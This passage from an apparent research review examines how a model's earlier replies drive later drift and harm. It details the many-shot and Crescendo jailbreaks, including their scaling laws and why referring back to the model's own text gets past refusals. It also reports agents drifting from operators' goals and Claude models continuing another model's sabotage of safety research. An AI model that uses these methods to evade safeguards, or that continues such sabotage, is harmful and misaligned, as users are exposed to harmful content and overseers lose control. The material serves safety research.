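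Measuring the model's internals hasn't replaced editing the conversation as a way to find which earlier replies contribute to drift. In Qwen3-14B, how much attention a reply received didn't distinguish replies whose removal helped from those whose removal did nothing. Helpful edits produced somewhat larger changes in the model's internal state at later user messages, but no single internal measure worked across tasks.

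These findings come from one benchmark, and the single-reply results come only from conversations that had gone badly.

### When another model wrote the record

Replacing a model's replies with another model's shows how much the effect depends on who wrote the text and how much on who continues it. Khraishi and colleagues' pairings of nine models gave 81 combinations, in which the second model wrote only the last reply. On a reading test, the final reply answered the tenth question about a passage. On an instruction-following test, it came at the third turn, by which time the user had added several rules that software could check. For model A followed by model B, they fitted

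Δ(A→B) = μ + α(A) + β(B) + ε

Here Δ is the change in the score compared with the same conversation written entirely by B, and μ is the average change over all pairs of different models. The prefix influence, α, is higher for models whose replies tend to help the next model. The suffix susceptibility, β, is higher for models that tend to benefit from continuing another model's replies. The last term, ε, is the part of the change specific to the pair.

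This sum explained 70% of the variance between pairs on the reading test and 74% on the instruction test, so the effect of a handoff can usually be predicted from the two models separately. With 200 conversations per pair on each test, 16 of the 72 pairs of different models showed statistically significant changes on the reading test and 18 did on the instruction test. Chance alone would produce about four on each. GPT-5 nano's success rate on the instruction test was 13 percentage points higher after Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies than after its own. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate was almost 8 points lower after GPT-5 nano's replies than after its own. Part of these differences may not come from any influence on the second model, since the score on this test also reflects how well the first model followed the early instructions.

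Susceptibility reflects the quality of B's own replies as well as its disposition, because those replies are the baseline. A weak model can gain from almost any other model's replies. GPT-5 nano had the highest susceptibility on the instruction test, at 0.078. Susceptibility also isn't stable between tasks. Its correlation across the two tests was only about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for prefix influence. A model's susceptibility on reading questions would therefore be a poor predictor of how it would handle a drifting companion chat.

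DeepSeek V3.2 lost the most from other models' replies on the reading test, and it was the only model that did worse when Li and colleagues neutralized its own replies. It may make better use of its own earlier work than other models do, but neither study tested that directly.

*Inherited Goal Drift* examines whether a model keeps following an operator's goal, rather than whether its answers stay correct. An AI agent ran a simulated investment fund. Its system prompt told it to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to invest in greener companies. The researchers scored drift from 0 (the whole budget in stocks that served the profit goal) to 1 (the whole budget in stocks that worked against it). Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but newer models barely did.

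Then the newer models continued from GPT-4o-mini's drifted record for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further, although they had resisted the same pressure on their own, so a model that resists a pushy user won't necessarily resist a bad record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

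Part of this apparent drift came from an unclear system prompt. The agents inherited GPT-4o-mini's green stocks as well as its messages. The weaker prompt didn't explicitly require the agent to use its entire budget for the goal, including stocks it already held, so an agent could reasonably have left those alone. With the stronger prompt, which did require this, GPT-5-mini went from partial drift to consistent recovery. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all, so ambiguity explains at most a small part of their drift.

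In another version, each model continued its own record. It pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch. Sonnet with reasoning did much better, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Stakeholders were also pressing for profit at that point, so the models' own record may not have been the only cause of the failures.

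The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, while other messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drifted record in this task, but Qwen3-235B was the main exception. The drift score here measures disobedience to the operator, and most people would consider the drifted behavior, treating the sickest first, better.

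When two models talk to each other, each builds on both its own earlier replies and its partner's. Ko and Geiping use the term "attractor" for the region of style and content where a model's debates with a copy of itself tend to end up. When they paired different models, each usually moved some way toward its partner's attractor. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 27%. Models also picked up their partners' habits, commenting more on the conversation itself when paired with Claude Haiku and becoming more flattering when paired with GPT-4o mini.

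Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude toward a "spiritual bliss" state of symbolic messages. One proposed explanation is that each copy echoed the other's positive tone and slightly intensified it. A sympathetic chatbot and a frustrated patient could escalate in a similar way. But a conversation can settle into a recognizable pattern without getting worse. The debates didn't consistently make the models' positions more extreme, and several models moved toward neutrality.

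### From wrong answers to harmful conduct

The accuracy experiments isolate the effect of earlier replies well but don't involve harm. Most of the evidence about harmful or safety-related conduct comes from studies that didn't edit the replies.

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) examined factual errors, sycophancy and refusal in conversations made up of benchmark questions. They measured how much more likely each behavior was after a reply that had shown it than after one that hadn't. On one set of risky requests, for example, models refused 90% of the time after refusing and 33% after answering, a gap of 57 percentage points.

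| Behavior and test set | Gap with similar questions in a row, average of three open models | Gap with the same question after different replies, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 57 points | 17 points |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 59 points | 5 points |
| Sycophancy, user's answer right | 33 points | 20 points |
| Sycophancy, user's answer wrong | 14 points | 13 points |
| Factual errors, Natural Questions | 13 points | 3 points |
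| Factual errors, TriviaQA | 12 points | 3 points |

The researchers placed similar questions next to each other, so a model might refuse two requests about weapons in a row without the first refusal affecting the second. The last column partly corrects for this by comparing replies to the same question. The gap for refusal then shrinks a great deal, although this compares one model with an average of three. The remaining gap can't be attributed entirely to the previous reply, since other parts of the conversations could differ.

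If refusals persist, a model's earlier replies can protect the user as well as harm them. In the medicine conversation, the model suggested talking to the doctor in turn 1, and neutralizing that reply might raise the endorsement rate.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) gave three open models two harmful requests, one about medical treatment and one about weapons, and had a copy of each model play a user who kept pressing. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the fifty-first. The decline continued even as a safety classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, so the latest message doesn't seem to explain it. Salmani and Lewis consider this consistent with an effect of the earlier conversation, including the model's own concessions. They also caution that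 a user can still be pursuing the original goal with a message that looks harmless, such as "Please continue" after the model has given half a set of weapon instructions.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran the closest experiment to a harmful version of inherited drift. It gave Claude models a record in which an agent had already begun to sabotage AI safety research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, though none sabotaged research unprompted. As UK AISI explains, a separate model wrote the record, so the Claude models were continuing another model's misconduct. They may respond differently to a record of their own misconduct.

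Earlier replies can probably also make a later one more or less harmful, and the effect probably varies between models. Its size is less certain. In the accuracy tests, the user wants the right answer and so never pushes toward the model's mistakes. The patient in the medicine case, however, wants the endorsement that the earlier replies already favor. In the invented replays, agreeable replies did far more harm when the user was pushing in the same direction. An experiment with a neutral user would miss that joint effect and could badly underestimate what the replies contribute in practice.

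Reasoning protected models in the running-total task, where they can recompute the sum without looking at their earlier answers, but that protection may not carry over either. Tang and colleagues found that models under social pressure sometimes gave in in their replies even when their reasoning contained the correct position, and more reasoning wouldn't necessarily fix that. Safety training might reduce the effect of earlier replies, however, since developers train models to refuse dangerous requests in many contexts. A good test would be to replace the unsafe replies in Salmani and Lewis's conversations with refusals from the same model, then compare the endings with those of unedited replays.

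## What many-shot and Crescendo jailbreaks show

Jailbreak research measures harmful replies directly, unlike most experiments on the effects of earlier replies. Two attacks published in 2024 are especially useful for separating causes. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker sends the model a long, invented record of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In Crescendo, the attacker holds a real conversation and escalates it by referring back to what the model has just written. Comparing the two helps show whether it matters who wrote the earlier replies.

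### A forged record

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), placed up to several hundred pairs of harmful questions and compliant answers before a final harmful request. A model without safety training had written the answers, and the researchers formatted the pairs as a past dialogue with the model under attack. On Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. On a test of malign personality traits, about 128 examples got all five tested models, including GPT-4, to give the undesirable answers.

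The attacker writes all of such a prompt, including the replies labeled as the model's. If an investigator replaced those replies with neutral text, the harmful ending would mostly disappear, and sorting the transcript by its labels would wrongly attribute the effect to A, the model's earlier replies. The standard attack also requires the developer interface, because products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert invented replies. The attacker therefore controls text that an operator's software would normally assemble.

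The model contributes its susceptibility, which Anil and colleagues measured with the probability that it assigned to particular harmful replies. This can reveal a change even when the attack almost never succeeds. Averaged over requests, the negative log-likelihood followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side falls as the harmful reply becomes more likely. C sets how high the curve starts, α sets how quickly further examples lower it, and K is a floor that no number of examples can get below. The attacker chooses n, whereas C, α and K describe how the model responds to text of that kind. The following probabilities are invented, with K set to 0:

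| Number of examples | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 6, α = 0.5 | 0.25% | 5.0% | 22% | 47% | 69% |
| C = 12, α = 0.5 | 0.0006% | 0.25% | 5.0% | 22% | 47% |
| C = 6, α = 0.25 | 0.25% | 1.4% | 5.0% | 12% | 22% |

In the top row, quadrupling the number of examples halves the negative log-likelihood, from 6 to 3 to 1.5 and so on. The model would almost never give the reply after one example but is likely to give it after 256, although the model itself has not changed.

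### The link with ordinary learning from examples

Anil and colleagues also found power-law curves when they gave models examples of harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, and measured how likely the target answers became. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works through ordinary in-context learning. But a shared curve is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because they also found two distinct mechanisms in a simplified mathematical model that both produce power laws.

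Other results in the paper make the link more plausible. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from examples and needed fewer of them before they gave harmful replies. Examples from a single unrelated category of harm had no effect, but a varied set that left out the requested category worked about as well as examples that matched the request. The model seems to have learned a general pattern of an assistant that complies with anything.

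This makes the weakness hard to remove without harming in-context learning, which has many legitimate uses. It also fits the suggestion that, in ordinary drift, a run of agreeable replies could act as examples for later ones. The medicine conversation has only eleven earlier replies, and a handful of examples had no effect in the attacks on Claude 2.0. But a companion model is probably much more likely to agree with a frustrated user than to help with a crime, so its curve would start from a higher probability.

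### What training and warnings changed

Anil and colleagues measured how the curve changed during two standard kinds of safety training, supervised fine-tuning on example replies and reinforcement learning. Both raised C, which made harmful replies less likely, but neither reduced α. They then trained models on the attack itself, rewarding or demonstrating harmless answers after records of up to ten examples. This also raised C, but α stayed about the same and K did not change significantly.

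The middle row of the invented table shows that after such training doubles C, the model looks far safer on short prompts, but an attacker who sends four times as many examples gets the old probability back. In general, multiplying C by m multiplies the number of examples needed by m^(1/α). If α is only 0.1, doubling C means the attacker needs 1,024 times as many examples, which may not fit in the context window. Raising C can therefore protect a model with limited context, as the researchers acknowledge. However, they also found that combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak could reduce the number of examples needed. A lower α, as in the bottom row, would weaken the effect of every added example. A higher K would cap the typical probability, at about 5% for K = 3.

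Some training might still lower α, since the experiments used models of the Claude 2.0 generation and the targeted training covered only short versions of the attack. The experiments do show that disposition has at least two parts: how ready a model is to misbehave at the outset, and how quickly its context changes that readiness. A benchmark of single requests measures only the first. Two models that both refuse every direct request could behave very differently after a long record of compliance, or after eleven turns with a persistent patient.

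Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. On one category of request, an attack with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. Adding examples of refusals before the prompt reduced this only to 54%, but adding a written warning before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. The 61% rate therefore depended on the absence of a warning as well as on the attacker's text and the model's disposition. As with other reminders, the warning's effect doesn't mean that its absence was the original cause. Anil and colleagues left open how much the warning would interfere with legitimate prompts that contain many examples.

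### Escalation through the model's own replies

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe the Crescendo jailbreak in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker starts with an innocuous question related to the real goal, then asks for small extensions of whatever the model has written, without needing to forge any text. The researchers attribute the attack's success to models' tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, "especially text generated by the LLM itself".

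In an automated version of Crescendo, GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages over at most ten rounds. Against GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of runs succeeded, and 98% of the 50 tasks succeeded at least once in ten runs. A reported success rate of 98% can therefore describe an attack that fails in nearly half of individual conversations.

When the target model refused a question, the software deleted that question from the model's conversation and tried another, leaving the model no record of having refused. Simhi and colleagues found that refusals tend to follow refusals, so deleting them may remove some protection that an ordinary conversation would keep. A finished Crescendo transcript also omits the failed attempts, which can make the model look more willing than it was.

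To test which turns mattered, Russinovich and colleagues took one successful three-message attack and left out or reworded parts of it. The target was Llama 2 70B, whose output probabilities can be inspected. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure", which usually meant compliance, or with "I", which usually meant a refusal, and did not judge full replies.

| Messages sent | Estimated compliance with the last one |
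|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three, with the third referring back | 99.9% |
| All three, with the third naming the content | under 1% |

Without the opening message, compliance with the final request dropped from 99.9% to 17.3%. Removing that message also removed the model's reply to it, so the drop measures the combined effect of both.

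The last row is the most informative. The first two messages and the user's goal were the same as in the successful sequence, but the final message named the forbidden content instead of referring back to it, and the model almost never complied. The earlier turns were therefore not sufficient by themselves, and the user's choice of words at the end decided the outcome. A reference to the model's own text may make the request seem like a continuation of something already accepted, or the explicit word may have triggered a refusal the model had learned in training. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

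Russinovich and colleagues also edited the model's last reply before the final request, keeping only its first sentence and then restoring the rest one sentence at a time. Compliance generally became more likely as related text accumulated, except when the restored sentence was a reminder that the subject was sensitive. One sentence had a particularly large effect, but the probability of compliance still reached 100% without it, and removing other influential sentences gave similar results. An analyst who only deleted single sentences from the complete reply might therefore conclude that none of them mattered.

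All of this evidence comes from one short example with a fairly mild goal, tested on a model from 2023 and scored by the first token of the reply. A reply can begin with "Sure" and still turn into a refusal. The differences are too large to dismiss, but one example can't show how often the pattern holds in other conversations.

### The same reply after different histories

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined activations during the attack in Llama 3 8B and a version hardened with "circuit breakers". This form of training changes the model's internal representations of harmful text so that it stops producing such text. For each version, they trained a classifier on activations from thousands of single-turn exchanges to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. The classifiers were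 more than 99% accurate on such exchanges.

The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations, changed only the text before the final harmful reply, and counted how many of the reply's tokens the classifier labeled harmful.

| Text before the final reply | Share of its tokens labeled harmful |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | Low |
| The full conversation as a single user message | Almost the same |
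| The full conversation with the model's replies masked | Higher in some conversations, little changed in others |
| A direct request for the harmful content | Much higher |

The classifier thus rated the same harmful words as harmless when they came at the end of a gradual conversation. Adding just one earlier turn to the final one usually produced most of the change. Putting the entire history in one user message removed the labels marking some of it as the assistant's, but this made almost no difference, and the attack generally still worked. Masking the model's replies kept the user's messages but stopped the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier text. This made a clear difference in some conversations, but in others the user's messages seemed to account for most of the effect.

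Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that the classifier may have picked up some difference between single-turn and multi-turn text other than harmfulness. They also chose conversations in which the attack had succeeded and studied only five in depth, on one small model.

The results for the hardened model show what can happen when developers train mainly against single requests. In earlier work, circuit breakers had cut the success rate of a range of single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%, but 54.2% of automated Crescendo runs still succeeded. Because these figures come from different attacks and studies, a fairer comparison is with the original model, on which Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time. Its success rate was 10 percentage points lower with circuit breakers. With at most 200 runs per model, that difference is about two standard errors, so the defense may have helped a little or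 hardly at all.

### Content, labels and authorship

An earlier reply could affect a later one because of what it says, because it is labeled as the model's, or because the model actually wrote it. The two Crescendo studies provide different amounts of evidence for each explanation.

The evidence is strongest for content. On Llama 2, adding sentences to the model's reply changed the chance of compliance while the user's messages stayed the same. On Llama 3, masking the replies changed how the model represented the ending in at least some conversations. Russinovich and colleagues also ran a simpler test on Llama 2. They wrote all the preceding text themselves, and the forbidden word still became more likely as the text became more suggestive of it.

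Labels seem to matter much less, at least in these models. The main evidence is the single-message test in the 2025 study, and many-shot jailbreaking supports it. When Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, C changed but α didn't change much, and the attack became, if anything, more effective. A model may still be able to work out who is speaking from the text, since its internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the usual labels over many examples.

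It remains largely untested whether a model is influenced more by replies it wrote itself. Moving the history into a user message changes its label, but the replies are still in the attacked model's own words and style. A proper test would replace each reply with one from another model that gives the same information at the same length. Many-shot jailbreaking shows that replies can influence a model that didn't write them. Comparing it with Crescendo can't show whether genuine replies have an additional effect, because a many-shot prompt contains hundreds of forged examples with openly harmful answers, while a Crescendo conversation has a few turns that mostly look harmless.

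Crescendo therefore seems to work because the model's replies supply material that makes the final request look like a natural next step. There is little evidence that it works because models trust or defend their own words in particular. The user asks for the material but usually couldn't have written it, so Bullwinkel and colleagues say the single-message version, in which the attacker would have to provide the replies, isn't a practical attack. The model's earlier replies can thus be a necessary cause even if the model would treat the same words from anyone else the same way.

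A similar comparison would be easy to run on the medicine conversation. An experimenter could paste the whole exchange into one user message, present it as a chat with a different assistant, and ask the final question again. If the endorsement rate stayed near 0.70, a tendency to stay consistent with its own earlier partial agreement wouldn't explain the model's answer. Newer models might respond differently from Llama 3 8B, especially if they can recognize text they didn't write.

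### How much of the conversation an attack needs

The Llama 2 example suggests that early turns are crucial, but a larger replay study suggests that attackers can often do without many of them. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, started with successful attacks by two automated methods. They deleted the attacker's earliest messages, sent the rest in a new conversation and let the model write fresh replies. For a success at turn j, they looked for the smallest number of final messages, k, that met the condition

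score with the last k messages ≥ original score − ε

where ε is a small tolerance. They then divided k by j, so a ratio of 1 means that the attack needed every message. In two-turn attacks the average was 0.73 for one method and 0.68 for the other. Since the ratio for two turns can only be 0.5 or 1, the final message alone was enough in 54% and 64% of cases. In 111 successful five-turn attacks the average was 0.51.

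Chance could make these ratios too low. If each length is replayed only once, the method will sometimes count the last two messages as enough even if they succeed in only 20% of replays. Replaying each length several times would give a better estimate. The attacks also came from software that may take unnecessary steps, whereas the Llama 2 example was already as short as its designers could easily make it.

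Wei and colleagues point out that a message can be unnecessary in the replay but still have been necessary for finding the attack. The attacker may have learned from the reply at turn 2 what to ask at turn 4. Deleting turn 2 but keeping the wording of turn 4 preserves anything the attacker learned, so the ratio measures how much of the history the model needs, not how much the attacker needed to develop the attack. Unlike the replays by Li and colleagues, these remove some of the user's messages, which also changes the replies, so the experiment alone can't separate S, U and A.

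Keeping older turns in the conversation sometimes made attacks less successful. When Wei and colleagues continued unsuccessful attacks from their most promising point, success rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points with the full earlier history and 17.4 points with only the messages needed to reach that point. For a second attack method, the gains were 14.2 and 19.2 points. Finding the shorter history took extra replays, which may have contributed to its advantage. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that every additional turn weakens a model's resistance.

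### How newer models do

GPT-4 and Llama 2 are far behind current models, and published success rates are a poor way to track improvement. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare the rates directly, because studies differ in their harmful tasks, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. It recommends that researchers report, among other things, whether success means one harmful reply or a completed harmful task.

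In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter by running five multi-turn attacks under the same conditions. One attack's success rate on GPT-5 was 71.1% according to its own judge but 12.0% when three judges had to agree. Another's rate on GPT-4o fell from 64.8% to 30.8% when the researchers limited retries and restarts. With a fixed budget and all three judges, Crescendo succeeded on 67.3% of harmful tasks against GPT-4o and 18.3% against GPT-5. The researchers note that GPT-5's lower rate may be partly due to safety filters around the model rather than its own disposition.

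They also swapped parts between the attacks and found that how an attack writes its messages mattered more than how it handles refusals or decides when to start over. The two strongest attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, adapt each message to the model's previous replies, while the weaker ones mostly plan ahead. This is consistent with the replies helping the attacker, though the attacks also differ in other ways.

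More recent models still vary a great deal. Wei and colleagues tested six models on 159 harmful tasks with five-turn attacks, then gave the unsuccessful X-Teaming attacks five more turns:

| Model | ActorBreaker, five turns | X-Teaming, five turns | X-Teaming, up to ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.2% | 13.8% | 22.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 13.2% | 15.1% | 18.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11.3% | 23.9% | 34.0% |
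| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.7% | 80.5% | 90.6% |

More turns give the attacker more chances, so the rise in successful attacks doesn't prove that the models weakened. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the first five turns succeeded in 13.8% of tasks, and the next five succeeded in about 10% of the remaining tasks.

The strongest models resist universal jailbreaks, which *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) defines as those that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The tests found none for the latest Claude and GPT models as of August, but found some for two other models. Individual attacks can still get through. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence reports that an automated search that kept adapting its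 prompts succeeded 10.1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. One-shot persuasion succeeded only 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 but 9.5% against Fable 5.1, so a newer version isn't necessarily more robust. These tests didn't focus on long conversations, and none of the results on newer models shows whether developers have lowered α.

Developers' own tests include conversations closer to the medicine case. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation than previous models did, and that Opus 5's multi-turn behavior is in line with Opus 4.8's. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes how its multi-turn tests work. Policy experts write a persona, goals and tactics for a simulated user, played by another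 Claude model. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

Without a system prompt or the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. It passed 60% (±14 points) of the multi-turn conversations on that subject. The gap doesn't measure drift, because the conversations use different scenarios and stricter grading and give the model several chances to fail. Even without drift, a model with a 95% chance of passing on each reply would pass about 60% of ten-reply conversations.

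Anthropic's reviewers did see signs of drift, however. The model sometimes loosened a limit it had already set, though not pervasively. In conversations about self-harm, it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help while still directing them to human support. This resembles the half-agreement at turn 3 of the medicine conversation.

With the system prompt from Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, the pass rate rose from 60% to 94% on self-harm conversations and from 84% to 100% on child safety. The simulated user responded to the model's new replies, so these differences include the prompt's indirect effects through the rest of the conversation. An operator who builds a companion app on the same model doesn't get that improvement unless the app's own system prompt includes comparable instructions.

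## Finding the decisive turns in a finished transcript

Replaying the eight versions of the medicine conversation shows whether the system prompt, the user's messages or the earlier replies mattered, but not which message or reply. With the final question fixed, the transcript has 23 other parts: the system prompt, eleven user messages and eleven replies. Keeping or neutralizing each one separately gives about 8.4 million versions. That is too many to run, so every practical method takes a shortcut, and the shortcuts fail in different ways.

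### Removing sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many sentences at once and work out afterwards which ones mattered. They make several dozen copies of the context, each missing a random selection of sentences. For each copy, they compute p, the probability that the model gives to the exact words of the original reply, or of one statement in it. They then fit a surrogate model, a simple formula that imitates the language model's behavior:

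log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's score. The fitting method sets most weights to exactly zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing sentences one at a time would have taken 98 copies. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, the method ranked the hidden text first more than 95% of the time.

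The pushing and the agreeable replies in the medicine conversation do most of their harm jointly, yet the formula fits quite well even though it only adds effects together. Fitted to the eight invented rates, it gives weights of 0.87 for the system prompt, 2.33 for the user's messages and 2.13 for the replies. It predicts a rate of 0.60 for the recorded conversation, compared with the true 0.70. Much of what looks like a joint effect in percentage points is additive in log-odds, the left side of the formula.

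The fitted formula does much worse when any one part is enough to cause the harm. If each of three parts can raise the rate from 0.01 to 0.70 by itself, the formula predicts 0.37 for a conversation with one part left, when the true rate is 0.70. Eleven agreeable replies could easily be redundant in this way. Removing them one at a time would be worse still, since every reply would look harmless.

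The method also explains particular words, but the companion model could endorse stopping the medicine in many ways, so an investigator should apply it to the sentence that contains the endorsement rather than the whole reply. The method needs the model's probabilities for supplied text, which hosted models often don't provide. Sampling fresh replies to each copy avoids both problems but takes more compute.

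### Tracing a statement back through the turns

A sentence at turn 12 may draw mostly on turn 11, which itself drew on turn 3. Scoring the whole history once tends to find turn 11 but miss turn 3. *Tokengeist* calls this provenance collapse and repeats the search to address it. The program scores all the earlier sentences, for example by the attention they receive from the target sentence, and keeps up to three of the highest-scoring turns. If one of those is a reply by the model, the program makes that reply the new target and searches again. It stops at user messages and system prompts.

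In one airline conversation, an agent told a customer that "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". A single search pointed to the message confirming the cancellation, which contained nothing about insurance. The repeated search found the turn where the agent judged the customer eligible, then the health reason the customer had given earlier.

The test used 3,592 statements from 622 customer-service and similar conversations. With average attention as the score, a single search found 11% to 38% of the original sources, depending on the model and dataset, and repeated searches found 82% to 94%. Scoring by similarity of meaning also found most of the sources but was much worse at recovering the steps in between.

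These figures measure agreement with provenance labels mostly written by language models and, as the paper acknowledges, not with what happened inside the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused it, which can differ when a model misreads something. Their tests also suggest that attention is an unreliable guide to causes, since it did nearly as well as random removal on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. In the large replay study by Li and colleagues, attention didn't distinguish harmful earlier replies from irrelevant ones.

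The stopping rule biases judgments of responsibility away from the model. The search continues through the model's replies and ends only at the user or the system prompt, so the origin in a completed trace is never the model. In the medicine chat, the trace might run from the endorsement back to the half-agreement at turn 3 and end at the patient's first complaint. That is where the topic came from, but the model turned the complaint into a concession. The rule also treats later user messages as independent sources, even when the user is quoting the model.

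### Rerunning from each step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) locates failures in AI agents, which act through tools as well as text, by rerunning their decisions. The program keeps everything before a chosen step, has the same model generate that step again, and lets the agent continue to the end. It repeats this many times. It can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history, or swap the model from that step on.

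Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step will seem to matter. Shah therefore places the cause at the latest step where redrawing the decision still prevents the failure in a significant share of runs. This works for an agent that decides to issue an improper refund and then carries out the decision mechanically. But in the medicine conversation, this rule would always place the cause at turn 12, because 30% of redrawn final replies avoid the endorsement.

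A better measure for a chat is how the rate changes from one starting point to the next. In these invented results, the user's messages stay as recorded and the model rewrites its replies from the given turn on:

| Replies regenerated from | Share of runs that end in an endorsement (invented) |
|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0.64 |
| Turn 2 | 0.55 |
| Turn 3 | 0.54 |
| Turn 4 | 0.67 |
| Turn 12 | 0.70 |

Keeping the recorded first reply, which suggested talking to the doctor, lowers the rate from 0.64 to 0.55. Keeping the half-agreement at turn 3 raises it from 0.54 to 0.67. The next eight replies together add only 0.03.

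These differences are much smaller than the drop from 0.70 to 0.12 when neutral text replaces all the replies, because here the comparison is with what the model normally writes. If the model would nearly always have conceded something at turn 3, the recorded concession adds almost nothing by this measure. The investigator should then ask how the model's disposition, the prompt and the user lead it to concede so readily, rather than attribute the concession to an unlucky reply.

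Shah validated the program only on small artificial examples with known answers. *CausalFlow* (2026) takes a related approach, replacing a step and looking for the smallest change that turns failure into success. This is useful for repairs, but a change that makes the run succeed doesn't necessarily undo the original cause, just as a reminder that works doesn't prove the system prompt was at fault.

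Replaying an agent also requires restoring more than its transcript. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. In one test, copies restored from the same state all agreed with each other but often differed from the original run, because the saved states left out the position in the random number sequence. They differed in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The final grades were still the same, so checking only outcomes would have missed the fault. A companion app with web search or a memory of past chats could have a similar problem, and comparing replays only with other replays wouldn't reveal it.

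### Training a model to mark the evidence

In *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, the researchers did most of the computation in advance by running many edited replays and training a small model, MTAG-Probe, to predict which user messages would matter. Their dataset, MTAG-Bench, has 4,167 conversations. The main benchmark contains 2,434, half adversarial and half benign. Another 1,146 only help train the model to recognize unsafe conversations, and the remaining 587 are harmless conversations on sensitive subjects that serve as a stress test.

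To label an unsafe conversation, they chose up to four user messages, near the first unsafe reply or earlier if they might have contributed. They replaced a message, or a phrase in it, with neutral text and replayed the conversation with the other user messages unchanged. A judge model scored how unsafe the result was. The label depended on Δ, the reduction in that score:

| Reduction in the unsafe score | Label |
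|---|---|
| Δ ≥ 0.40 | strong evidence |
| 0.25 ≤ Δ < 0.40 | weak evidence |
| Δ between −0.15 and 0.15 | usable as a negative control |

Of the 1,217 adversarial conversations in the main benchmark, 632 contained a phrase with strong evidence and 6 had only weak evidence. In the other 579, no phrase met either threshold. Some of those 579 probably weren't failures, since two human annotators both judged only 41.9% of the test conversations in that group at least partly unsafe, compared with 84.2% of those with strong evidence. In some of the rest, the cause may have been spread over several messages, and editing one phrase at a time can't find it.

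The researchers compared MTAG-Probe with two language models asked to name the evidence directly, the model that had given the unsafe reply and the safety judge used to build the dataset. The comparison covers 250 test conversations, 100 with labeled evidence and 150 without. F1 combines the share of marked turns that were correct with the share of correct turns that were marked. A false attribution means marking any user turn in a conversation with no labeled evidence.

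| Method | Turn-level F1 | Top-ranked turn correct | False attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTAG-Probe | 63.6 | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| Model that gave the unsafe reply | 35.6 | 59.0% | 99.3% |
| Safety judge | 39.5 | 83.0% | 94.7% |

The safety judge's first choice was the right turn almost as often as MTAG-Probe's. Its main fault was marking too many other turns. For an investigator who already knows that a conversation ended badly, a judge's first choice is therefore a better lead than its F1 suggests, but its full list is nearly useless. MTAG-Probe isn't very selective either, marking at least one turn in 42.2% of the harmless stress-test conversations.

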